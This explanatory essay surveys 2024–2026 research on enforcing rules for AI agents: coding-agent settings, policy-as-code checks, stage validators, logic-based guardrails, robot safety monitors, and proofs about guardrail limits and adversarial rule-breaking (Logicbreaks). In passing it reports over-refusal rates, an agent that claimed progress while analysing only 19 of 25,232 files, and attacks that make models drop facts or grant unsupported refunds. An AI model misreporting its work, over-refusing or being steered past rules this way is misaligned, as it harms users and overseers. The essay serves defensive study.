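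A deny setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No setting can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls can recognise commands and file locations but can't inspect the content that the agent is saving. Other rules have conditions that the controls can't check. One rule allows `npm publish`, which releases a software package, only when the developer is preparing a release. A setting can block the command, but it can't check whether a release is being prepared. The file doesn't show its author which rules have a matching control and which depend on the model.

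Software may still be able to enforce some of the other 95 per cent. Yan excluded hooks, which are small programs that developers can attach to Claude Code, and a hook could scan files for secrets. The word search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files. The study shows only that the existing settings give developers very little protection on their own.

### Which rules a program can check

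The share is much higher when developers are willing to write code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the policies for three test agents: an airline's customer-service assistant, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The medical test had no safety policy, so they had language models write one. They judged that conventional code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 per cent): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records.

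Simple checks were enough for 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements. Most of these checks resembled the refund function. One, for example, confirmed that a ticket belonged to the customer before cancelling it. In other cases, the software itself asked the user for confirmation or displayed a fixed message. Only five requirements, all medical, needed methods that track the order of actions or the movement of information.

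The 74 and 4.4 per cent figures differ partly because Hong and colleagues counted any check a programmer could write, while Yan counted only ready-made settings. An airline assistant also has a short list of tools, so its developers can work out the dangerous actions in advance, whereas a coding agent can run almost any command. The 74 per cent applies to policies that someone had already written fairly precisely. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and found that 61 per cent stated no policy and another 24 per cent gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

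The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of topics in a conversation, and common sense. Under the airline's policy, for example, the assistant should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A simple program can't reliably recognise an explicit request in free text. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay".

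They then ran the agents with and without the checks, leaving the written policy in the system prompt both times. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
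| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23 | 59 | 67 |
| Medical records, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62 | not measured | not measured |

Violations necessarily fell to zero with the checks on, because the same checks determined what counted as a violation. The task completion results are more informative, since a common objection to guardrails is that they make agents less useful. Completion rose in every test, although the gains for the airline were too small to rule out chance. Based on the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action helps because the agent gets an error message explaining the problem and can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

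Some of these checks still rely on the model for their input. The guarded version of the airline's cancellation tool takes the customer's ID from the agent and compares it with the ticket owner's ID. If an attacker got the agent to supply the owner's ID, the request would pass. The refund function avoids this by taking the customer's identity from the login.

### Generating checks from a written policy

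Hong and colleagues wrote the checks for 23 medical requirements by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate this step. Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a language that software can enforce. Their system uses Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what in a computer system. A ban on clearance refunds would look like this:

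```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PayRefund", resource)
when { resource.on_clearance };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the order. Cedar rejects any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. So if another rule permits refunds for faulty goods, order B still gets no refund, and the two rules don't contradict each other as they did in plain logic.

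The pipeline begins with an ordinary program that reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists their actions and data fields. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then drafts Cedar rules from the written policy and the system prompt. Conventional software, the "hard critic", rejects drafts that contain syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions or rules that can never have an effect. A second language model, the "soft critic", judges whether the draft means the same as the policy and prompt. The first model revises the draft using their comments until it passes. When the agent runs, a separate engine checks each action against the finished rules. If the engine itself fails, the action is blocked.

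Only the soft critic judges meaning, so the errors of meaning that solvers miss can get through here as well.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on the medical policy by replaying recorded runs of the agents. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The researchers take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten checks. But nobody was trying to break the policy in those runs, and a rule that blocked every change would have scored 100 per cent. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. A live agent might have complied after reading the error message, but this could not happen in a replay. The study did not measure whether agents could still do their work under the rules, although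 the researchers warn that developers tend to switch off policies that are too strict.

The written policy also lacked necessary detail, so the researchers had a model copy further rules from Hong and colleagues' code to make the comparison fair. Cedar considers each request separately, so enforcing a limit of one refund per order would need a record of earlier refunds from somewhere else.

Before anyone converts a rule, they have to decide whether it is suitable. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, propose four questions:

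1. Can a program decide whether the agent followed the rule?
2. Does following it leave lasting evidence, such as a file?
3. Does the rule apply at a boundary between stages of the task?
4. Can the sentence leave the prompt without taking other useful information with it?

A rule moves out of the prompt only if all four answers are yes. "Inspect the parcel before paying the refund" would qualify, since the warehouse record is evidence of the inspection and the payment stage can wait for that record. "Be patient with upset customers" stays in the prompt because it fails the first question.

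StateGate then runs the agent one stage at a time. After each stage, a validator checks the files the agent produced and ignores the agent's account of its progress. If something is missing, the agent repeats the stage with a list of the gaps. After a set number of failures, the run stops.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that compliance with externally checked rules does not depend on the length of the prompt. If each of *m* required steps has a probability δ of a failed check, the probability of completing all of them is (1 − δ)^m, which equals 1 when δ is zero. For rules in prose, they assume that the probability that a model acts on any given sentence falls towards zero as the prompt grows, so the decline in compliance they predict follows from that assumption. An external check can also stop a run, because it can block an agent that lacks the required evidence but can't make the agent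 produce it. Their formula leaves out these stopped runs.

The StateGate experiment consists of one task, finding a hidden flaw that let users bypass a program's login. Of four setups, only StateGate found it. Another setup had checks between stages but relied on the agent's own report of what it had done within each stage. In that setup, the agent converted 25,232 program files into readable form and analysed 19 of them. With StateGate, the agent converted 178 and analysed them all. Outside evidence can catch this kind of shortcut, but a single task doesn't show how often it would help.

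### When a rule depends on meaning

A program can look up an order's price in a database, but someone or something has to judge whether a request is harmful before a program can apply a rule about it. The simplest solution is to give a model the whole policy and let it both judge the request and apply the rules.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Models read 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with a written policy, and had to list every rule the conversation broke. The policies have three levels. At the first, each policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditional requirements, bringing the total to about 29. The third has 33 rules, written using invented concepts that the policy defines. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's list was exactly right.

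| Model | Independent rules | Interdependent rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

An answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right, so scores fall partly because the number of rules grows. A model that judged each rule correctly 96.4 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right in 56 per cent of cases with 16 rules and 35 per cent with 29. GPT-5.5's scores are very close to these, so they don't show that exceptions are especially hard for it. At the third level, the same calculation predicts 30 per cent, but GPT-5.5 scored only 12.9 per cent, so the invented concepts did make the task harder.

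For most models, though, exceptions were the largest source of error at the second level. Models often responded to a phrase that seemed to trigger an exception without accounting for details showing that the exception did not apply. An assistant with the shop's policy might see "clearance" in a customer's message and refuse a refund for a full-price order.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for dividing the work. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying custom policies, was almost never completely right (2.0 per cent) when it had to process a whole policy with interdependent rules. Its score rose to 42.3 per cent when it received one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, and a program assembled the answers. GPT-5.5 also improved on interdependent rules, from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent, but dropped from 54.0 to 47.8 per cent on independent ones.

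Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, divide the work further by having a model estimate the facts and a logic program apply the policy. After a chatbot drafts a reply, a model considers a series of statements about the request and the draft, such as "the request is harmful". For each statement, the system compares how likely the model is to answer "True" or "False":

```
probability of the fact = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))
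```

ProbLog, a version of Prolog that works with probabilities, then applies the rules. In simplified form, two of them are:

```
unsafe_compliance :- harmful_request, harmful_response.
over_refusal      :- benign_context, response_refuses.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Unsafe compliance is giving harmful help, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. In one case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot drafted a refusal. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 to a refusal and 0.621 to a harmless context. ProbLog multiplied them to get 0.54, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system instructed the chatbot to answer.

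The researchers used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Many of the safe ones merely sound dangerous. Phi-3, a small model, wrote all the replies, and a different model scored them.

| Method | Unsafe compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| Model as judge | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5 | 14.4 |

PL-Guard let through one unsafe reply to the model judge's 12, but it refused 36 harmless requests to the judge's 13. Whether 11 fewer harmful replies are worth 23 more needless refusals depends on what the chatbot is for. A plain prose policy in the prompt eliminated unsafe compliance, which complicates the view that rules belong elsewhere, although the model also refused a third of the harmless requests. XSTest consists of straightforward requests, however, so it gives little indication of how well the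 prose policy would resist an attacker.

PL-Guard's one unsafe reply seems to have been to a request for another person's official record. The model estimated only a 0.060 probability that this request was harmful, so ProbLog, reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate, found no violation. Chatterji and colleagues point out that the reply was arguably safe, since it directed the user to the appropriate government office. They add that the recorded probabilities show where to fix the policy, for instance by adding a statement about other people's records.

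Multiplying the probabilities creates another problem. If a request and a reply each have a 0.7 probability of being harmful, the product is 0.49, just under the threshold, so the reply goes through. The calculation treats the two as independent, although harmful replies mostly follow harmful requests. PL-Guard also doesn't block replies itself. It passes its recommendation back to the chatbot as text, and the chatbot, which writes the final reply, might not follow it.

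Robots face a similar difficulty, because the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. Turning on a microwave is fine unless there is a fork inside. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a model describes the scene from the robot's camera and checks the next action with small logical tests that it writes and that run as Python code. The system also tracks unfinished obligations. If a robot turns on a stove and doesn't turn it off within a certain number of steps, the system inserts a step to turn it off.

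The table gives average percentages for three robot agents in a simulated home. AgentSpec uses rules that people wrote in advance, and ThinkSafe has a model judge each action.

| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed | Long tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 96.2 | 8.0 |
| AgentSpec | 66.2 | 91.2 | 6.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6 | 24.1 | 4.0 |
| RoboSafe | 4.8 | 89.0 | 32.0 |

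The fixed rules rarely blocked ordinary tasks, but they missed most of the hazards. The model judge caught the hazards but also stopped three quarters of the ordinary tasks. RoboSafe did well on both measures, and its rate of hazardous tasks stayed at about 5 per cent when the instructions included a jailbreak. It also stopped two staged hazards on a real robotic arm, but the robots completed only a third of the long tasks safely. Since a model writes the tests, running them as code doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. If the description of the scene leaves out the fork, the tests won't stop the robot from turning on the microwave.

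### What Vassilev's proof covers

Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. NIST, where Vassilev works, concludes in its announcement that some prompt can always get an AI system to ignore its rules, and that an attacker only has to find it. If this applied to every kind of guardrail, the refund function would be vulnerable too.

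The proof assumes that a policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It represents the guardrails as a checker that confirms a statement about a prompt only when the checker has a valid proof of that statement. In the ideal version, computing power is unlimited and prompts can be any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces another. A second version limits prompt length and assumes far fewer guardrails than possible prompts.

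The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. In the ideal version, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs up to that length, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
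2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms it.
3. That search program needs to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of other code. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n*.
4. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

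The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how short a program can produce the prompt, not whether the policy forbids it. A guardrail can block the prompt without settling that question. If the shop decided to reject every message containing the word "clearance", a one-line filter would enforce that policy perfectly, even though there are infinitely many such messages. Vassilev therefore needs a further argument to conclude that some prompt defeats every set of guardrails. The paper argues informally that language is so ambiguous that people can disguise harmful intent in endless ways. That is plausible for rules about meaning, but it is not part of the proof.

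In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a given text violates it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements of arithmetic is not, nor is a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not establish how often a guard will make mistakes in practice.

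Vassilev's list of guardrails includes approval steps and other checks on actions, but the security theorems concern prompts. A message may well persuade the assistant to request a refund for order B, but the refund function does not classify prompts and will still find the clearance price. Amer and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for monitors, which observe a program's actions and can stop each one before it happens. A perfect monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. The refund rule meets this condition because checking it takes only a few comparisons with the database.

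Vassilev's advice is compatible with this view. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. A check at the moment of payment limits the damage, since a successful prompt then leads only to a rejected request.

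Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules people have given it, and only on actions it can observe. If the assistant can also issue gift vouchers and nobody has added a price check to that tool, the customer with order B could still get a voucher for the full amount.

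## Whether symbolic reasoning survives misleading text

A customer's email about order A might also mention the weather or another shop's rules. The shop's own policy might contradict what a model learned in training, for instance by refunding opened goods but not unopened ones. Both kinds of text can mislead a language model when it translates them into logic, although in principle neither should affect the formal reasoning that follows. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion that the others support, so unrelated facts can't cancel Refund(A). An unusual policy doesn't matter either, because a solver uses only the premises it is given.

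*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested this on LogicBench, a set of 520 yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the prose conditions, a model either answered immediately or used chain of thought. In the formal condition, it translated the passage and question into formal logic for a theorem prover, much as in *Logic-LM*.

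### Noise and negated premises

The first change added irrelevant sentences, or noise, to the beginning of the passage. Noise should not alter the answer. There were three kinds:

| Noise | Example | Difficulty for a translator |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | A sentence from Wikipedia giving the road distance to a town | Hard or impossible to write in first-order logic |
| Logical | "All dresses are clothes" | Easy to write, but looks like a premise |
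| Tautological | "True is not false" | Simple, but many notations have no symbols for "true" and "false" |

The second change negated part of a premise, which should reverse the answer. If a passage states that all men are immortal and Socrates is a man, the right answer to "Is Socrates mortal?" is no. Hoppe and colleagues call the negated premises counterfactual. They altered 160 problems this way and combined the negations with each kind of noise.

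The seven models were GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1. When the prover could not parse a translation, the system chose yes or no at random.

Average accuracy in prose stayed at 73 to 74 per cent whatever the noise. Formalisation did about as well as prose on the original problems but lost 4 to 11 points under noise, with the largest losses from logical and tautological sentences. These are the results for logical noise, in per cent:

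| Model | Chain of thought | Formalisation | Translations that ran | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73 | 52 | 4 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64 | 61 | 37 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 54 | 23 | 69 |
| Mistral Small | 72 | 51 | 12 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 63 | 47 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 71 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 73 | 74 | 80 |

The last two columns explain most of the loss. The model translates the distraction along with everything else, and a prover that can't parse one line rejects the whole input. For the shop, the input might look like this:

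```
Within30Days(A)   Unopened(A)   FullPrice(A)
Within30Days(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ FullPrice(x) → Refund(x)
¬(True → False)
```

The first two lines are enough to derive Refund(A). The third is true and wouldn't change the result, but if the grammar has no symbols for "true" and "false", the prover never reaches the refund rule. Undefined truth constants like these were the most common syntax error the noise caused. Encyclopedic sentences did less damage, apparently because models tended to leave them out of the translation.

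Random guessing then pulls the score towards 50 per cent. If a share *r* of translations run and a share *a* of those give the right answer, the expected accuracy is:

```
accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × 0.5
```

For Gemma 2 9B this gives 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.5, or about 51 per cent, close to the 52 observed. Nearly all of its answers were guesses, so we can learn almost nothing about formal reasoning from its score. If GPT-4o-mini had used chain of thought whenever a translation failed, it would have scored about 80 per cent, level with prose. This assumes that chain of thought did as well on those problems as on the rest. Hoppe and colleagues suggest prose as a backup.

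Adding more logical sentences made formalisation steadily worse, since each could introduce a new construction. Adding one tautology lowered accuracy, but adding more did not lower it further.

### Other notations and error messages

Hoppe and colleagues also compared ordinary first-order logic notation with a version in which every variable starts with a question mark, and with TPTP, a plain-text language for theorem provers. The best notation differed between models, and none prevented the losses from noise. With TPTP, 75 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's translations of the original problems ran, compared with 21 per cent under logical noise and 1 per cent under tautological noise.

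In another set of tests, the model had up to three chances to repair its translation. It received a bare notice of a parsing error, a message identifying the fault, or that message plus warnings about likely errors of meaning, such as a predicate that appeared in the question but nowhere in the premises. All three kinds of feedback reduced syntax errors under noise, but none raised accuracy consistently. On problems with encyclopedic noise, specific messages increased the share of Llama 3.1 70B's translations that would run, from 78 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 72 to 70 per cent. The repaired translations did no better than the random guesses used in place of translations that failed to run. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, however, rose by four points under logical noise.

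### Why negated premises hurt both approaches

Counterfactual premises lowered average accuracy by 12 to 13 points in both prose and logic. Chain of thought fell from 74 to 62 per cent. It stayed at 62 per cent when the passage also contained logical noise, while immediate answers averaged 56 per cent and formalisation 54.

When premises were negated, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in ordinary first-order notation fell by 20 points. Syntax can't explain the loss, because its translations ran 99 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent on the original problems. Hoppe and colleagues infer that models often failed to translate the added negation correctly. If the shop's policy said that opened orders get a refund, a model might write the more familiar `Unopened(x) → Refund(x)`. GPT-4o-mini's loss was smaller in TPTP notation, at 12 points, but the experiment doesn't show why.

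The size of these losses is uncertain because the two sets of problems had different proportions of "no" among their correct answers. In the original set, 340 of the 520 correct answers were "no", while the counterfactual set was balanced. The accuracy of a model that always answered "no" would fall from 65 to 50 per cent even though the negations had no effect on it. Comparing the 160 altered problems with their originals would remove this doubt.

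### Certifying each step during generation

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, got much better results from formal logic with a tool called LogicGuide. Instead of translating a problem and handing it over, the model mixes ordinary sentences with formal statements, and the tool restricts what it can write in the formal parts. For the example about Fae the cat, the output would look roughly like this:

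```
axiom:  (cat 'x) -> (carnivore 'x)
axiom:  (cat fae)
goal:   (carnivore fae)
infer:  (carnivore fae)      Fae is a carnivore.
```

When the model starts an "infer" statement, a theorem-proving program called Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step from the axioms and earlier inferences. The software then blocks any token that doesn't continue one of these conclusions, so the model can choose only among valid steps. In "axiom" and "goal" statements, the software enforces only correct syntax, so the model can still misread a sentence.

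Poesia and colleagues were particularly interested in belief bias, also called the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose some librarians are happy and some happy people are healthy. It doesn't follow that some librarians are healthy, because the happy librarians and the healthy happy people may be different people. But the conclusion is plausible, so people and models often accept the argument.

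On arguments with believable conclusions, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 13B tended to answer "valid" every time. The best of them, GPT-3.5, was right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were almost always right, whether the conclusions were believable, unbelievable or about made-up things, and LLaMA was right 60 to 77 per cent of the time. In a version of ProntoQA whose rules contradict common sense, GPT-4 without LogicGuide scored 89 per cent on the longest problems, although it was nearly perfect when the rules were true. GPT-3 with LogicGuide was nearly perfect on both versions.

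Another test, closer to the shop's situation, used 60 problems about managing calendars. The model had to decide whether the rules permitted, required or forbade an action, and the problems included irrelevant rules. LogicGuide raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61.6 to 80.0 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 66.7 to 78.3.

Beliefs could still interfere after a valid step. In one problem, GPT-3.5 correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep, but then treated this as a contradiction and stopped.

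### Reconciling the two results

The two studies differ most in how they handle syntax. When Poesia and colleagues switched off the constraints on formalisation, GPT-3.5 produced malformed statements in 11.5 per cent of 400 problems, compared with none when the constraints were on. In the experiments of Hoppe and colleagues, most of the damage from noise came from unreadable translations, so a similar constraint would probably have prevented much of it. But if the grammar has no truth constants, a model forced to translate "True is not false" might produce a well-formed formula that means something else.

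When nothing more follows from the axioms, LogicGuide reports this, and the model declined to answer in 78 per cent of such cases. By contrast, Hoppe and colleagues' system guessed when a translation failed, without marking those answers as guesses.

The results on belief are harder to reconcile. LogicGuide has no protection against a dropped negation, the error that Hoppe and colleagues suspected, yet its models derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 per cent of solutions, mostly because of a missing negation. The error was most likely rare because the artificial rules of ProntoQA and ProofWriter use less varied language than the everyday situations in LogicBench. On ProofWriter, where LLaMA translated less consistently, LogicGuide lowered its accuracy.

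A method can also resist misleading content without being accurate. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, used 81 FOLIO problems in which earlier researchers had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones, leaving the answers unchanged. They tested LINC, which translates each problem into logic ten times, runs each translation through a prover and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy changed by less than five points with all five models. Chain of thought dropped by 26 points with Mistral 7B and 20 with Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed with the other three. LINC was so much less accurate on the original problems, however, that chain of thought still outperformed it with every model on the implausible versions. With Llama, chain of thought scored 73 per cent on those versions and LINC scored 56.

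### Tests from 2026

All of these models are now old. Two studies from 2026 examine the same question with newer models, but neither repeats Hoppe and colleagues' design.

The first is the comparison by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke that found solvers more accurate on long deductions. They also added irrelevant facts and rules to problems needing six to nine steps. Between the lowest and highest levels of distraction, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 77.0 per cent for chain of thought and from 86.7 to 83.7 per cent for the solver version. Adding copies of facts and rules with the names changed had little effect on either. Chain of thought was also less accurate on problems with more negations (84.9 per cent with the fewest, 78.9 with the most), while the solver's accuracy barely changed (87.0 and 86.3).

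This reverses the earlier pattern, even though this system also guessed when a translation failed. One possible reason is that the models were better. Another is that the researchers generated their distractions from the same simple kind of logic as the problems, with nothing resembling a Wikipedia sentence or a tautology, so a model that could translate the premises could also translate the distractions.

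The second study comes from a shared task, in which research teams build systems for the same problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the data for the basic version consists of 960 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to translate each statement for a prover. The content effect in the table is the average gap in accuracy, in points, between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones, so zero means no bias.

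| Method | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the prose | 84.2 | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas itself | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| Model translates, prover judges | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| Model judges the prose, irrelevant premises added | 83.4 | 14.9 |
| Model translates, prover judges, irrelevant premises added | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The second row matters most for symbolic prompting. The prover protected against bias from the model's beliefs, but writing the argument in symbols did not, and may have made the bias worse. The predicates still have names such as `bird` and `animal`, so the formulas may trigger the same associations as the sentences.

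Even an unbiased system would show some content effect by chance. Kartáč and colleagues derive an approximate expected value for a system with accuracy *a* and *N* arguments in each of the four groups:

```
expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))
```

If the 500 validation examples were evenly divided, an unbiased system with 95.8 per cent accuracy would score about 2.0, so the prover version's 2.3 does not indicate bias. The prose version's 14.7 is far above the 3.7 expected at its accuracy.

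As in the earlier study, irrelevant premises lowered the prover version's score more than the prose version's (4.7 points against 0.8), but the prover version started high enough to stay well ahead. It also identified the relevant premises better, by removing each in turn and checking whether the conclusion still followed. Syntax was again a weak point when the model wrote directly in the prover's own notation: 18 per cent of formulas contained errors, accuracy fell to 86.0 per cent and the content effect rose to 12.2. The main system avoided this by having the model write in LaTeX, a common notation for mathematics, which a simple program then converted into the prover's notation.

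A solver protects deduction from irrelevant or unbelievable text when the sentences are easy to translate into logic. The evidence on natural text is older and less favourable, and symbols without a solver have shown no such protection.

### An experiment that would settle the point

A decisive test would give the same current models four versions of the same natural passages: unchanged, with each kind of noise, with a negated premise, and with both. Each model would reason in prose, reason in symbols without a solver, translate the passages freely for a solver, and translate them under a grammar that rules out malformed lines and includes truth constants. The researchers would compare each altered problem with its original and use equal numbers of problems with "yes" and "no" answers. They would count failed translations separately instead of replacing them with guesses, and people would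 check a sample of the formulas against the text.

If the constrained grammar restored the accuracy lost to noise, syntax errors would be the cause, and developers could fix them with ordinary software. If negated premises still lowered the solver's accuracy and the checked formulas lacked the negations, the model's priors would be distorting the translation, and improving the solver would not help.

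## Whether a rule written in logic resists attack better than one in prose

Irrelevant sentences and surprising premises mislead a model by accident, but an attacker chooses text to mislead it, can try again after failing, and usually wants a particular result, such as a refund for order B. The second dispute is whether the shop would pay fewer refunds to attackers if its system prompt stated the rule as a formula.

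A rule written in logic might resist attack better than one in prose because it is more precise and leaves less to argue about. Under the ambiguous instruction from earlier, "Refund orders that are recent or faulty and not on clearance", a customer with a recent clearance order can claim a refund by insisting that "not on clearance" applies only to faulty orders. The bracketed formula rules out that reading. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that models also exploit ambiguity. When a user's ambiguous request conflicted with their system instructions, they selectively misread the request to suit those instructions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found early signs that models apply rules more consistently when the rules are rewritten to be less ambiguous.

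The opposite expectation is that writing a rule in logic does not make it more resistant to attack, because the model still processes the rule together with the rest of its input. A persuasive email in that input could then override a clear rule as easily as a vague one.

Both could be partly right, because attacks differ. Some attackers dispute what a rule means, and a formula should help there. Others try to make the model disregard the rule, or accept the rule and lie about the facts. Even a precisely worded rule can't show whether order B was full-price. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), simulated customers who lied about their eligibility obtained a forbidden change in 20.0 per cent of trials against an ordinary agent, 12.5 per cent when software checked the agent's action, and 8.7 per cent when the workflow required evidence from the agent's tools.

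### Three properties of correct rule-following

Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Logicbreaks*, offer a theory of how added text makes a model break rules. They treat rule-following as forward chaining over Horn rules. Their rules contain no variables, so the shop would need a separate set for each order. Suppose the warehouse reports that order A is sealed, and the shop has these two rules:

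```
Sealed(A) → Unopened(A)
Within30Days(A) ∧ Unopened(A) ∧ FullPrice(A) → Refund(A)
```

Forward chaining then takes two passes, where s₀ is the set of starting facts and s₁ and s₂ are the sets after each pass:

```
s₀ = {Within30Days(A), FullPrice(A), Sealed(A)}
s₁ = s₀ plus Unopened(A)
s₂ = s₁ plus Refund(A)
```

Xue and colleagues prove that a sequence of fact sets matches forward chaining exactly when it has three properties.

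| Property | Requirement | A failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Every fact in one set is also in the next | FullPrice(A) is missing from s₁, so the refund rule never applies |
| Maximal | If a set contains all of a rule's conditions, the next set contains its conclusion | s₁ contains all three conditions, but s₂ lacks Refund(A) |
| Sound | Every new fact is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were all in the previous set | Refund(B) appears although FullPrice(B) was never a fact |

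The properties fully describe forward chaining, so any departure from the rules breaks at least one. Which one an attacker needs to break depends on how the shop writes its policy. If a rule grants refunds, only an unsupported conclusion costs the shop money, while the other two failures deprive a customer of a refund. If the policy is a ban such as Clearance(B) → Deny(B), the attacker can also succeed by making the model drop the fact Clearance(B) or skip the rule.

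### What the theory shows about attacks

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the result. Xue and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can carry out one pass of forward chaining, and that running it repeatedly reproduces the whole derivation, as long as there are not too many rules or passes.

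They then prove that an attacker can break each property by adding something to the input, without changing the rules. This is the part of the theory most relevant to the dispute, because the rules reach this model in an unambiguous numerical code, and the model follows them perfectly until the attacker adds something. Precision is therefore not enough to make a rule secure. It could still make attacks harder to find, which the proof doesn't address. The additions in the proof are also numbers, and may not correspond to any real words.

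To test whether the failures occur in practice, the researchers first trained small transformers on the same numerical code. Additions taken from the theory, with only minor changes, made these models lose facts and skip rules but did not make them reach chosen unsupported conclusions. Searching for attacks directly on the trained models produced all three failures, with success rates of 99 to 100 per cent for lost facts, 100 per cent for skipped rules and 57 to 77 per cent for unsupported conclusions.

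They also trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to work out from plain English recipes which items a player can make in the video game Minecraft. Automated attacks made it lose a fact in 14 to 21 per cent of attempts and skip a rule in 11 to 29 per cent. Attacks meant to make it reach an unsupported conclusion succeeded every time. That failure had not carried over from the theory, yet it was the easiest to cause in text. The shop therefore can't assume that a rule granting refunds is safer than a ban.

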